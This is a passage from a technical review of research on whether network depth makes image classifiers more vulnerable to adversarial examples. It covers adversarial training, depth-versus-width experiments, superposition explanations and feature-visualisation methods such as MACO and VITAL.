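| elShehaby and Matrawy, traffic | Number of weights, layer widths | Accuracy without an attack |

Changing a network's depth also changes its width, its number of weights, or both. A fair study would therefore need two groups of networks. In one group, all networks would have the same width, so deeper networks would have more weights. In the other, deeper networks would be narrower, to keep the number of weights constant. For example, a fully connected network with 5 hidden layers has 4 weight matrices between those layers, and one with 17 has 16. Halving the width makes each matrix a quarter of the size, so the total number of weights between hidden layers stays the same. If vulnerability rose with depth in both groups, the number of weights could not be the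 whole explanation.

The researchers would also need to:

1. Train each network several times from different starting weights, to see whether the effect of depth is larger than the variation between runs.
2. Repeat the comparison with and without skip connections and batch normalisation.
3. Compare networks at similar accuracy, and also after full training, since early stopping can change the result.
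4. Attack the logits with many small steps from several starting points, and add an attack that needs no gradients.
5. Report robust accuracy over a range of budgets, and check that it falls to zero when the budget is large enough to replace the whole image. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak.

Comparisons of vision transformers with different depths are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025) ran the closest recent experiment in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*. They trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and randomly skipped parts of the network, more often in late layers than in early ones, to limit its Lipschitz constant. This made the network more robust to FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, the experiment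 did not vary the number of layers in the network, so it does not show whether a shallower transformer would be harder to attack.

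## Does depth help once a network is trained to resist attack?

After standard training, extra layers made some networks easier to attack and others harder. Researchers have compared depths more systematically in networks that went through adversarial training, a leading defence against adversarial examples. Extra layers can help these networks, but where the layers are added often matters more than how many there are.

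### Training against an attacker

Standard training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst altered version of each image. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, write the problem as

min over θ of E[ max over x′ of Loss(f_θ(x′), y) ], subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

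where θ stands for the weights, y is the correct label of the image x, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with PGD. With the settings that Huang, Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, each round of training goes as follows:

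1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from where it started, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then start again with a new batch.

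Each adjustment of the weights takes ten extra gradient calculations, so training costs roughly eleven times as much as usual.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of original and altered images. Madry and colleagues introduced the version above, which uses only altered images, in 2018. They found that wider networks became substantially more robust, and they argued that resisting attacks requires a more complicated decision boundary than classifying the original images does.

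For example, suppose each input is two numbers, with class A at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and class B at (0, 0.4). A horizontal line at height 0.2 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.3, each point becomes a square. B's square reaches down to height 0.1, while the A squares on either side reach up to 0.3, so no straight line can separate the two classes. A boundary that bends around B's square still can, because the squares do not touch. A linear classifier is enough for standard training here, but adversarial training needs at least one hidden layer.

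This explains why capacity should help, but capacity can come from depth or from width.

### Very deep networks on ImageNet

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) tested much deeper networks than usual. They trained ResNets on ImageNet with a 30-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, then measured robust accuracy with a 2,000-step attack.

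| Network | Accuracy on original images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

The values in both columns increase with every row. With standard training, accuracy levelled off beyond ResNet-200. Going from 152 layers to 338 added 2.4 percentage points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of ordinary accuracy with standard training. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks usually called deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

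The gains are steady, but each one takes many more layers. ResNet-638 has about four times as many layers as ResNet-152 and scores 4.5 points higher, or roughly two points for each doubling. Changing the batch size for ResNet-152 moved its robust accuracy by about one point, so the smaller differences between neighbouring rows may not mean much. The deeper networks also have more weights, and Xie and Yuille did not train wider networks of the same size for comparison. They added layers to make the networks larger, so the table is better evidence that capacity helps than that depth itself does.

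The attacker in these tests also had to make the network produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random from the thousand classes. Robust accuracy usually means accuracy against an attacker who can settle for any wrong label. That is an easier task, so robust accuracy measured that way would be lower than the figures in the table.

How the networks handled batch normalisation mattered more than their depth. When Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on original and altered images together, its robust accuracy was 20.9%. Leaving out the original images raised it to 39.2%. They argue that the two kinds of image produce different averages inside the network, and that batch normalisation works badly when it uses one average for both. Keeping separate averages raised robust accuracy to 38.3% even with the original images included. This gain of 17.4 points was almost four times what they later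 gained by adding 486 layers.

These experiments also show that testing with a short attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. One ResNet-152, trained on the mixture with a five-step attack, classified 41.5% of images correctly after ten attack steps, 17.6% after 20, 0.2% after 100 and none after 500.

### Early layers and late layers

Huang, Wang and colleagues studied where to add layers. They started from WRN-34-10, a wide residual network that researchers often use to test defences. It has an initial convolution followed by three stages of five blocks, with two convolutions in each block. Later stages work on coarser versions of the image but have more channels. The researchers tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, for a total of 125 combinations. They trained all 125 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD.

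More weights did not reliably help. Some networks with about 20 million weights were more robust than others with over 80 million, and the robustness of networks with about 20 million differed by as much as 6 percentage points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last of their three stages. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third, while the standard design, with five in each, ranked 45th.

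The winner is slightly deeper than the standard network, with 17 blocks rather than 15, but it has only about half as many weights because a block in the last stage has far more channels than one in the first. When the researchers changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust, while removing some from the last stage made it more robust. However, a network with the last stage removed entirely scored 2 points lower than the standard network.

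Making the last stage narrower worked about as well as making it shallower. Cutting its width to 40% of the standard value gave a robust accuracy of 55.0% with 17 million weights. The researchers then scaled the width of every stage in this network and kept its depth fixed. Robust accuracy rose from 50.9% with 1.07 million weights to 55.4% with 68 million, and more than nine-tenths of that gain was reached by 17 million weights.

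Huang, Wang and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between capacity and sensitivity. Extra layers and channels add the capacity a network needs to fit the altered images, but they can also magnify the attacker's changes. Their theoretical support is the 2021 bound, which grows 2.83-fold per layer but is only an upper limit on sensitivity.

Their measurements are more useful. Shrinking the last stage reduced how far an attack could move the logits. It also increased the share of images whose label the attack could not change, so smaller logits alone do not explain the improvement. Shrinking the second stage also made the logits less sensitive, but robustness got worse, so low sensitivity alone does not make a network robust.

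The size of the effect depends on the attack. A network built by the researchers' rule outperformed a standard one of nearly the same size by 2.3 points against 20-step PGD but by only 0.9 against AutoAttack. The differences among the 125 networks might also shrink under AutoAttack.

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found a different reason to pay attention to the early layers. They froze some layers of trained networks and retrained the rest from scratch, with attacks if the original training was standard and without them if it was adversarial.

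Siddiqui and Breuel found that, on CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early layers had been trained adversarially. Adversarially retraining only the late layers of an ordinary network did not help much. Standard retraining of just the first two of six modules in an adversarially trained network removed its robustness, with little effect on its ordinary accuracy. In ResNet-18, the benefit of adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers. On ImageNet, where they tested only ResNet-50 and used a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, the middle layers also mattered.

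They suggest that an attack creates combinations of activations in the early layers that natural images rarely produce and that later layers cannot process correctly, rather than making the early layers' output for a dog look like their normal output for a cat. In their maps of the activations, altered and natural images already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped by the fourth.

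Xie and Yuille similarly found that filters learned from altered images also work on original ones, but not the reverse. They took a ResNet-152 trained only on altered images and retrained just its batch normalisation on original images, which raised its accuracy on original images from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead adjusted the batch normalisation of an ordinary network to altered images, its accuracy under attack was 0%.

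The evidence about early and late layers concerns where layers sit in a network, not how many there are. But it suggests why studies of depth can disagree. Two researchers who each add ten layers may get opposite results if one adds them near the input and the other near the output.

### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide?

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) came closest to comparing depth and width fairly. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, they adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks, most of them on CIFAR-10.

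They first varied depth alone, in 343 combinations across the three stages, and then width alone, in 512. Neither depth nor width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. As in the earlier study, the best networks had fewer blocks and channels in the last stage.

Next they fixed the amount of computation and made depth and width compete for it. They measured depth by the total number of blocks in the three stages, and width by the sum of the stages' widening factors, which say how many times wider each stage is than a basic ResNet. The share of depth is then

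r = blocks / (blocks + widening factors).

Robust accuracy rose steadily with r until about 0.7, then fell rapidly. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were therefore more robust than shallow and wide ones, up to a point.

The standard WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and a widening factor of 10 in each of its three stages, so r = 12/(12 + 30), or 0.29. The network that Huang, Lu and colleagues recommend for about the same amount of computation has 35 blocks and widening factors that add up to 15, so r = 35/(35 + 15), or 0.7. The value 0.7 has no meaning outside this family of networks, because r compares a number of blocks with multiples of a basic width, and measuring width in a different unit would change r for the same network.

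The narrow design's advantage does not come from extra weights. With ordinary blocks, the recommended network has about 19 million weights, roughly half as many as WRN-28-10. It was also more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many weights and needs 8 times as much computation.

The researchers also redesigned the blocks and called the resulting networks RobustResNets. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. All the networks in it were trained with the same adversarial training method.

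| Network | Blocks | Weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 12 | 36.5 million | 51.7% |
| WRN-34-12 | 15 | 66.5 million | 52.0% |
| WRN-46-14 | 21 | 128 million | 52.6% |
| WRN-70-16 | 33 | 267 million | 52.8% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 35 | 19.2 million | 54.4% |

Making the standard design deeper and wider multiplied the number of weights by seven and added about one point. RobustResNet-A1 did better with the fewest weights in the table, but its lead comes from the new blocks as well as its depth.

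Training data can matter more than any of these choices. Huang, Wang and colleagues got 51.8% under AutoAttack from WRN-34-12 with one training method and 61.0% with another that used 500,000 additional images, though the change of method may account for some of the difference. Huang, Lu and colleagues reached 61.1% with a longer training recipe and no additional images. With 500,000 additional images, RobustResNet-A1 reached 63.7% and ranked seventh on the RobustBench leaderboard in December 2022. The six entries above it used networks with at least 250 million more weights. These figures are nearly four years old and are not the current record. Robust accuracy was then far below ordinary accuracy, which was already above 90% for some adversarially trained networks.

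### Does packing in more features make a network vulnerable?

A different explanation of adversarial examples makes the advantage of deep, narrow networks look surprising. It starts from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another.

A feature here is a property of the input, such as "has fur", that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap. Reading off feature j then gives

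a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where a_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction, each direction has length 1, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference.

On natural images the interference is usually small, because few features are active at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "has fur" by 0.1. If a photograph activates three of them with a strength of 1, they add at most 0.3 to the reading, and the network can remove this with a threshold. If an attacker instead changes the strength of every feature by 0.05, the direct change to "has fur" adds 0.05, but the other 100 features add 0.005 each, or 0.5 in total, which is enough to pass the threshold. This is the same arithmetic as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers, with features in place of pixels.

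Elhage and colleagues proposed this account in 2022, based on toy models whose features they knew exactly. When they allowed an attacker to change the input by a tenth of its average size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with models trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. A model represents more features in the same units when each feature is rarer in the data, so they could control superposition by changing how rare the features were.

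Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per unit, but it dipped when the models arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The pattern of overlap therefore matters as well as the amount. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Models trained without it had about twice as much interference, on average, as those trained with it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial classification task in which the correct label always follows from the input. This let them check whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. When the network had to represent the classes with a smaller number of units, PGD found attacks that closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between the classes' directions (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When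 it had one unit per class, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

These experiments make a good case that superposition can cause vulnerability. As Stevinson and colleagues say, they don't show that vulnerability requires it.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects, such as a higher logit for "ship" when the attack makes the network classify a truck as a car. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 units and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class.

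This shows that attacks exploit the overlaps when there are many. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that accuracy under attack was low at every width. If overlap in this layer were the main reason for the vulnerability, widening the layer should have helped considerably. Superposition in earlier layers might still be responsible, but the main experiments did not measure it.

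Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, which try to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training may instead make a network ignore fine detail, leaving simpler activations that are easier to rewrite however much their directions overlap.

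Shi and colleagues describe 2025 work by Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features differently and found that it can rise as robustness improves. The number rose on simple tasks when the network had spare capacity, and fell on complex tasks or when capacity was limited. So adversarial training does not always work by making networks represent fewer features.

The deep, narrow networks of Huang, Lu and colleagues were harder to attack than shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation. This is a further problem for the idea that tightly packed features make a network vulnerable. If narrow layers have to pack their features more tightly, the deep, narrow networks should have been easier to attack.

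A narrow layer need not have more superposition than a wide one. Superposition depends on the number of features per unit, and a deeper network can spread its features over more layers. Suppose each layer of a wide network represents 2,000 features with 1,000 units, or two per unit. A layer in a narrower, deeper network might represent 800 features with 500 units, or 1.6 per unit, and would have less superposition despite being narrower.

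That answer fails if every layer must carry all the image information that later layers need. In the example, 500 units would have to represent all 2,000 features, or four per unit. The requirement is plausible for residual networks, because their skip connections pass information from block to block. But Huang, Lu and colleagues did not count features, so their results cannot show which description is right.

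Their results are also an imperfect test because all their networks were adversarially trained. If this training reduces superposition, as it did in Gorton and Lewis's toy models, it may have removed much of the difference between narrow and wide networks that the objection relies on. The rapid loss of robustness above r = 0.7 could even come from too much superposition in very narrow layers, though a lack of capacity would explain it equally well.

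The superposition account also does not clearly predict that depth is safe. Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit interference at every layer and that the errors build up on the way to the output. If every layer packed its features equally tightly, those errors would have more layers in which to grow in a deeper network.

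## How does feature visualisation work, and why does it give noise when unconstrained?

An image optimised to activate a unit, a channel or a direction in a layer's activations should contain only what raises that activation. Researchers can also look for what it responds to in real photographs that activate it strongly, but those photographs include whatever else was in the scene. If a unit responds to beaks, for example, the photographs that activate it most may all show branches as well.

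### The search, step by step

Olah and colleagues made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as the activation of one channel across the whole image.
2. Start from random noise.
3. Shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random.
4. Run the network on the result and compute the gradient of the target with respect to the image.
5. Change the image a little in the direction that raises the target.
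6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the image has gone through 2,560 steps.

Step 3 is the regulariser. Other researchers subtract a penalty from the target or blur the image after each step.

When the target is a class, its logit gives better pictures than its probability. A trick that Olah and colleagues tried suggests that the faint signal from softmax is not the whole reason. They maximised the logarithm of the probability,

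log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k),

whose derivative with respect to the class's own logit is 1 − P_c. This is close to 1 when the class is unlikely, so the signal is strong from the start. But the trick seemed no better than maximising the probability itself. The derivatives with respect to the rival logits still add up to −(1 − P_c), so the search has as much reason to lower the rivals as to raise the class.

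### Why the image fills with noise

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves are broad and make up the sky or the side of a car, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. In photographs, the high frequencies are much weaker than the low ones.

Without a regulariser, Olah and colleagues got images full of high-frequency patterns that activated the target unit strongly but meant nothing to a person. Adjusting the step size did not help. When the optimisation ran for a long time, some of what the unit detects in photographs tended to appear too, but the noise still dominated. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples and do not claim to fully understand why the patterns form.

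Part of the noise comes from the way convolutional networks shrink an image. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time instead of one, which halves the width and height of the output. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example with a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. With a stride of 2, the filter covers every pixel once, so three pixels in each block of four get a gradient of 1 and the fourth gets −1. This creates a regular grid in the gradient across the image. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by all four weights in turn, so they would all get the same gradient, 2.

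Some layers treat pixels even less evenly. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain 1 × 1 convolutions with a stride of 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a layer passes a gradient to only a quarter of the positions in its input. Max-pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps the largest value in each small window, so only that value gets a gradient. Average-pooling shares the gradient equally among all the values in the window.

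Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much of the gradient was high-frequency at each layer of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The high-frequency share jumped where the networks shrink the image and changed little across the other layers of ResNet-50. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same pattern, so the pattern comes from the network's design rather than its training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the high-frequency share.

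Standard ResNets with 18 to 152 layers all shrink the image in five steps, so the deeper ones do not have more places where this pattern can arise.

Changing the pixels in the gradient's grid pattern does raise the network's output, so the grid is not a calculation error, and the search keeps adding to it.

### What each remedy adds to the picture

Every remedy brings in an assumption about what images should look like. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this precise. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the peak of

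exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)),

so the regulariser acts like a probability distribution over images, whether or not anyone meant it to. The finished picture reflects both factors.

The simplest remedy is to suppress high frequencies, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. This removes noise but also weakens real edges and fine textures, so any softness in the result may come from the remedy. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but not across strong edges, reduces this problem.

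Random shifts and rotations instead favour patterns that still activate the target after a small movement. The 2 × 2 filter shows why this helps. The table gives its output for two images whose pixels are all 1 or −1.

| Image | Lined up with the filter | Shifted by one pixel across, down or both | Average of the four positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid from the gradient | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Every pixel 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

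The grid scores higher than the plain image when the image stays still, but moving the image at random reverses this. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and resized them by up to 5%.

These movements also keep the search away from the strongest activations. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) visualised classes in FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The images reached an average logit of 3.2 with random transformations and 12.4 without them. An image made with transformations shows a pattern that still activates the network after being moved, which may not be the pattern that activates it most.

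Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second model, trained on photographs, considers plausible. The search might adjust the input to an image generator, for example, instead of adjusting pixels. With a good prior, even the class probability becomes a sensible target, because

p(x) × p(c | x) = p(x | c) × p(c).

The left side is the classifier's probability for class c times the prior p(x), which a discriminative classifier lacks. Since p(c) does not depend on the image, maximising the left side finds the most likely image of class c.

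These pictures are the most realistic, but it can be hard to tell which parts came from the network and which from the prior. If a unit responds only to a pair of dark spots, a generator trained on faces may draw a whole face around them. *DEXTER* (2025) goes further and adjusts a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion until the resulting picture activates the chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can produce images only of what words can describe, and many features inside a network have no name.

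The last remedy changes how the search moves. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and so do the three colour channels. Olah and colleagues therefore adjusted the strengths of the waves that make up the image (a Fourier basis), rescaled so that all frequencies were equally strong in typical images. They treated the colours similarly, using correlations measured in the training set.

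Suppose a low-frequency wave is typically ten times as strong as a high-frequency one, and the gradient in pixel space is equally large for both. A gradient step in pixel space changes both by the same amount. In the rescaled basis, one unit of the low-frequency wave equals ten ordinary units, so its gradient is ten times as large and each unit of movement changes the image ten times as much. Plain gradient ascent in this basis therefore changes the low-frequency wave a hundred times as much as the high-frequency one.

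The rescaling changes how quickly the search approaches the maxima and which it reaches first, but not which images are maxima, so in principle it adds nothing that the network does not respond to. But researchers stop the search long before it reaches a maximum, so the choice of basis does affect the picture. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

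### Are deeper networks harder to visualise?

Fel and colleagues say it is common knowledge among practitioners that deeper models need more and larger random transformations, and that the Fourier method fails on modern networks however many transformations it uses. To see why, they used a vision transformer to generate ten images for each of the thousand ImageNet classes, then compared the average strength of each frequency with that in real photographs. The generated images had far too much high-frequency content. They did not see this excess with LeNet or VGG, and suggest that boosting the low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep.

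These networks differ in more than depth, however, and shrinking the image cannot explain the pattern by itself either. VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers, while the vision transformer has none, and Muzellec and Fel's group found that transformers have smoother gradients.

Their remedy, called MACO, separates each wave's magnitude from its phase. The magnitude is the wave's strength, and the phase determines where its light and dark bands fall. If r is the magnitude and φ the phase, the wave's entry in the Fourier basis is

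z = r × e^(iφ).

MACO fixes every magnitude r at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phase φ. This stops high frequencies from building up and halves the number of values to optimise. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from phase. They also randomly cropped the image and added random noise to it.

The test used 500 images per network. The table shows how far each network's internal activations for these images were from its activations for real photographs of the same class, and how often VGG-16 recognised the intended class.

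| Network | Distance, Fourier | Distance, MACO | Recognised, Fourier | Recognised, MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,473 | 30% | 64% |
| ViT | 1,817 | 1,097 | 30% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,837 | 1,248 | 20% | 90% |

Fel and colleagues then tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. They used data from 174 people, who saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would activate a class more strongly. People who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen Fourier images or none. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no images.

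The study is also a rough test of depth. Participants found ViT significantly harder to predict than VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but those two did not differ significantly, although ResNet-50 has about three times as many layers. The ViT result may not be due to the visualisations, because the analysis estimated a single effect of the network across all participants, including those who saw no pictures. ViT may be harder to predict even without them.

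MACO assumes that every picture should have the frequency content of an average photograph. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to break this rule, for example to show that a network relies on an unnatural cue.

### Newer methods for residual networks and transformers

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image to real photographs instead of maximising the activation. It records how strongly each channel responds across photographs of a class, then adjusts a new image until its responses have a similar distribution. This discourages repetition, since an image with thirty dog faces would produce many more strong responses than a normal photograph. For a unit inside the network, the method uses patches of photographs that activate that unit and gives more weight to the responses that matter for it.

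They used CLIP, which had no part in making the images, to classify each one. The last column shows CLIP's accuracy on real photographs that the visualised network classified correctly.

| Visualised network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
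| ViT-L/16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The last two networks both have 24 blocks, but one cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and the other into 32-pixel patches. With MACO, CLIP recognised more than four times as many images from the network with larger patches as from the other. DenseNet-121 has more than twice as many layers as ResNet-50, yet the gap in recognition between them is smaller. Depth therefore can't account for most of the variation in this table, though the networks differ in too many ways to rule out a smaller effect.

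MACO did much worse in Görgün and colleagues' tests than in Fel and colleagues'. Görgün and colleagues report that ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 29% of the MACO images made for it, whereas Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of their MACO images. The two groups used different image sizes and may have used different versions of ResNet-50, so neither result can be assumed to hold for MACO in general.

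VITAL's images are recognisable partly because real photographs determine what they should contain. The images therefore show how the network represents typical dogs, but not necessarily which pattern would make it most confident in the label "dog".

Zhou and colleagues also replaced maximisation, but with sampling. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, and at each step nudged the picture towards a higher activation. The aim is to draw images from

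q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the generator's distribution, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the nudge. If β is 1, raising the activation by 2 makes an image about 7.4 times as likely as it would otherwise be. The result is a range of plausible images instead of one extreme.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features from a large convolutional version of DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92, at similar levels of activation. Four raters is a small sample. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their prior may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

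Feature visualisation can produce recognisable features from a deep transformer without a learned prior. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images through V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer vision transformer, and a second model that predicts brain activity from V-JEPA 2's activations. When they targeted a brain region that responds to faces, all five runs produced features such as eyes and noses. One optimised image raised the predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did.

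However, they restricted the image to waves at least eight pixels long, which excludes most of the usual noise from the start. They also made the main images grey, because colour let the search add high-frequency texture. They replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the method had ever produced.

### Late layers, deep networks and failed methods

Many visualisation studies compare layers at different positions inside one network, rather than networks of different depths. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), for example, examines the same channel at the input of a residual block, just before the block adds that input back, and just after. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, visualise intermediate layers as well as outputs in convolutional networks and vision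 transformers.

Pictures of late units may well be noisier because their gradients pass back through more shrinking steps, rather than because they pass through more layers. In a ResNet, the gradient of a late unit passes through all five shrinking steps, while that of an early unit passes through only one or two. Muzellec and colleagues' measurements suggest that each step adds high-frequency content. Adding fifty blocks between two of these steps would make the network much deeper without adding a shrinking step.

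The visualisation method can also make a picture unrecognisable. CLIP recognised 6.7% of the images Görgün and colleagues generated from ResNet-50 with the Fourier method, and 66.6% of those they generated with VITAL. The network was the same both times, so its resistance to attack was too. Researchers could learn about fragility from such pictures only if they used the same method on networks whose robustness they had measured separately. They might find a difference, since adversarially trained networks produced fewer high-frequency patterns in studies that Fel and colleagues cite.

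## Does a strange visualisation show that a network is vulnerable?

The argument that strange visualisations show deep networks to be vulnerable has three premises:

1. Without a regulariser, the image that most activates a unit or class looks like nonsense.
2. The deeper the network, the stranger this image looks.
3. The stranger the image, the easier it is to mislead the network with small changes to photographs.

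The third premise matters most. Without it, the pictures are no evidence about attacks at all.

### Networks whose pictures need no regulariser

The first premise holds for most networks after standard training, but not for all networks. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared ResNet-50 networks after standard and adversarial training. The attacks during adversarial training could change an image by an L2 distance of up to 3, which is about 2 of the 256 brightness levels for each colour value if the change is spread evenly.

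The researchers chose a unit in the last layer before the logits, started from noise or a photograph, and followed the gradient for 200 steps without a regulariser. They let the image move a distance of up to 1,000, which is more than the distance between any two images of this size. After standard training, the results were often meaningless or looked much like the starting image. After adversarial training, recognisable features appeared. Different starting images led to the same feature for a given unit, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

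The next table shows the accuracy of these networks and of VGG-16, with and without a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 3. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | Restricted ImageNet | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard training | 73.4% | 0.35% | 98.2% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 0.13% | 98.0% | 4.7% |
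| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 57.9% | 35.2% | 92.4% | 81.9% |

Adversarial training limits how a network responds within a distance of 3 of its training images, yet it also changed the pictures that the search found much farther away. Engstrom and colleagues tested the distances in between. They searched for a change to one photograph, within a given distance, that would make the network's last layer before the logits respond as it did to a second photograph. A small change was enough for a close match after standard training, but a change much larger than 3 was needed after adversarial training. With no limit on the change, the image found for the adversarially trained network resembled the second photograph.

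The same approach works for whole classes. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised the class scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and got varied, realistic pictures. They started from random images with the same averages and pixel correlations as photographs of the class, so some of the realism may come from the starting images.

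Santurkar and colleagues scored their pictures in two ways. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. On ImageNet, their pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a purpose-built image generator, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Their pictures scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers suggest that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which other classifiers also label confidently, and that this inflates the Inception Score. The network that produced the pictures classified images correctly only 45% of the time.

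Pictures also seem to become clearer gradually as a network becomes more robust. *MAGIC* (2022) reports that a network's gradients look more structured as the perturbation budget used in adversarial training grows. Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that adversarial training makes the network learn more high-level features. Another, which *MAGIC* attributes to Kim and colleagues, is that it keeps the gradients closer to the directions in which natural images vary.

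An unclear picture from plain gradient ascent does not prove that a network is vulnerable, because these experiments cover only networks that became robust through adversarial training. The extremely deep random networks that Bartlett and colleagues analysed are also robust, because their output hardly depends on the input, and there is no reason to expect clear pictures from them. For networks with standard training, an unclear picture adds little information, since nearly all of them fail under a strong attack.

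### Do deeper networks give stranger pictures?

Engstrom and colleagues' comparison of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 gives the second premise some support. They report that VGG networks tend to produce better pictures than other standard classifiers, and VGG-16 is much shallower than ResNet-50.

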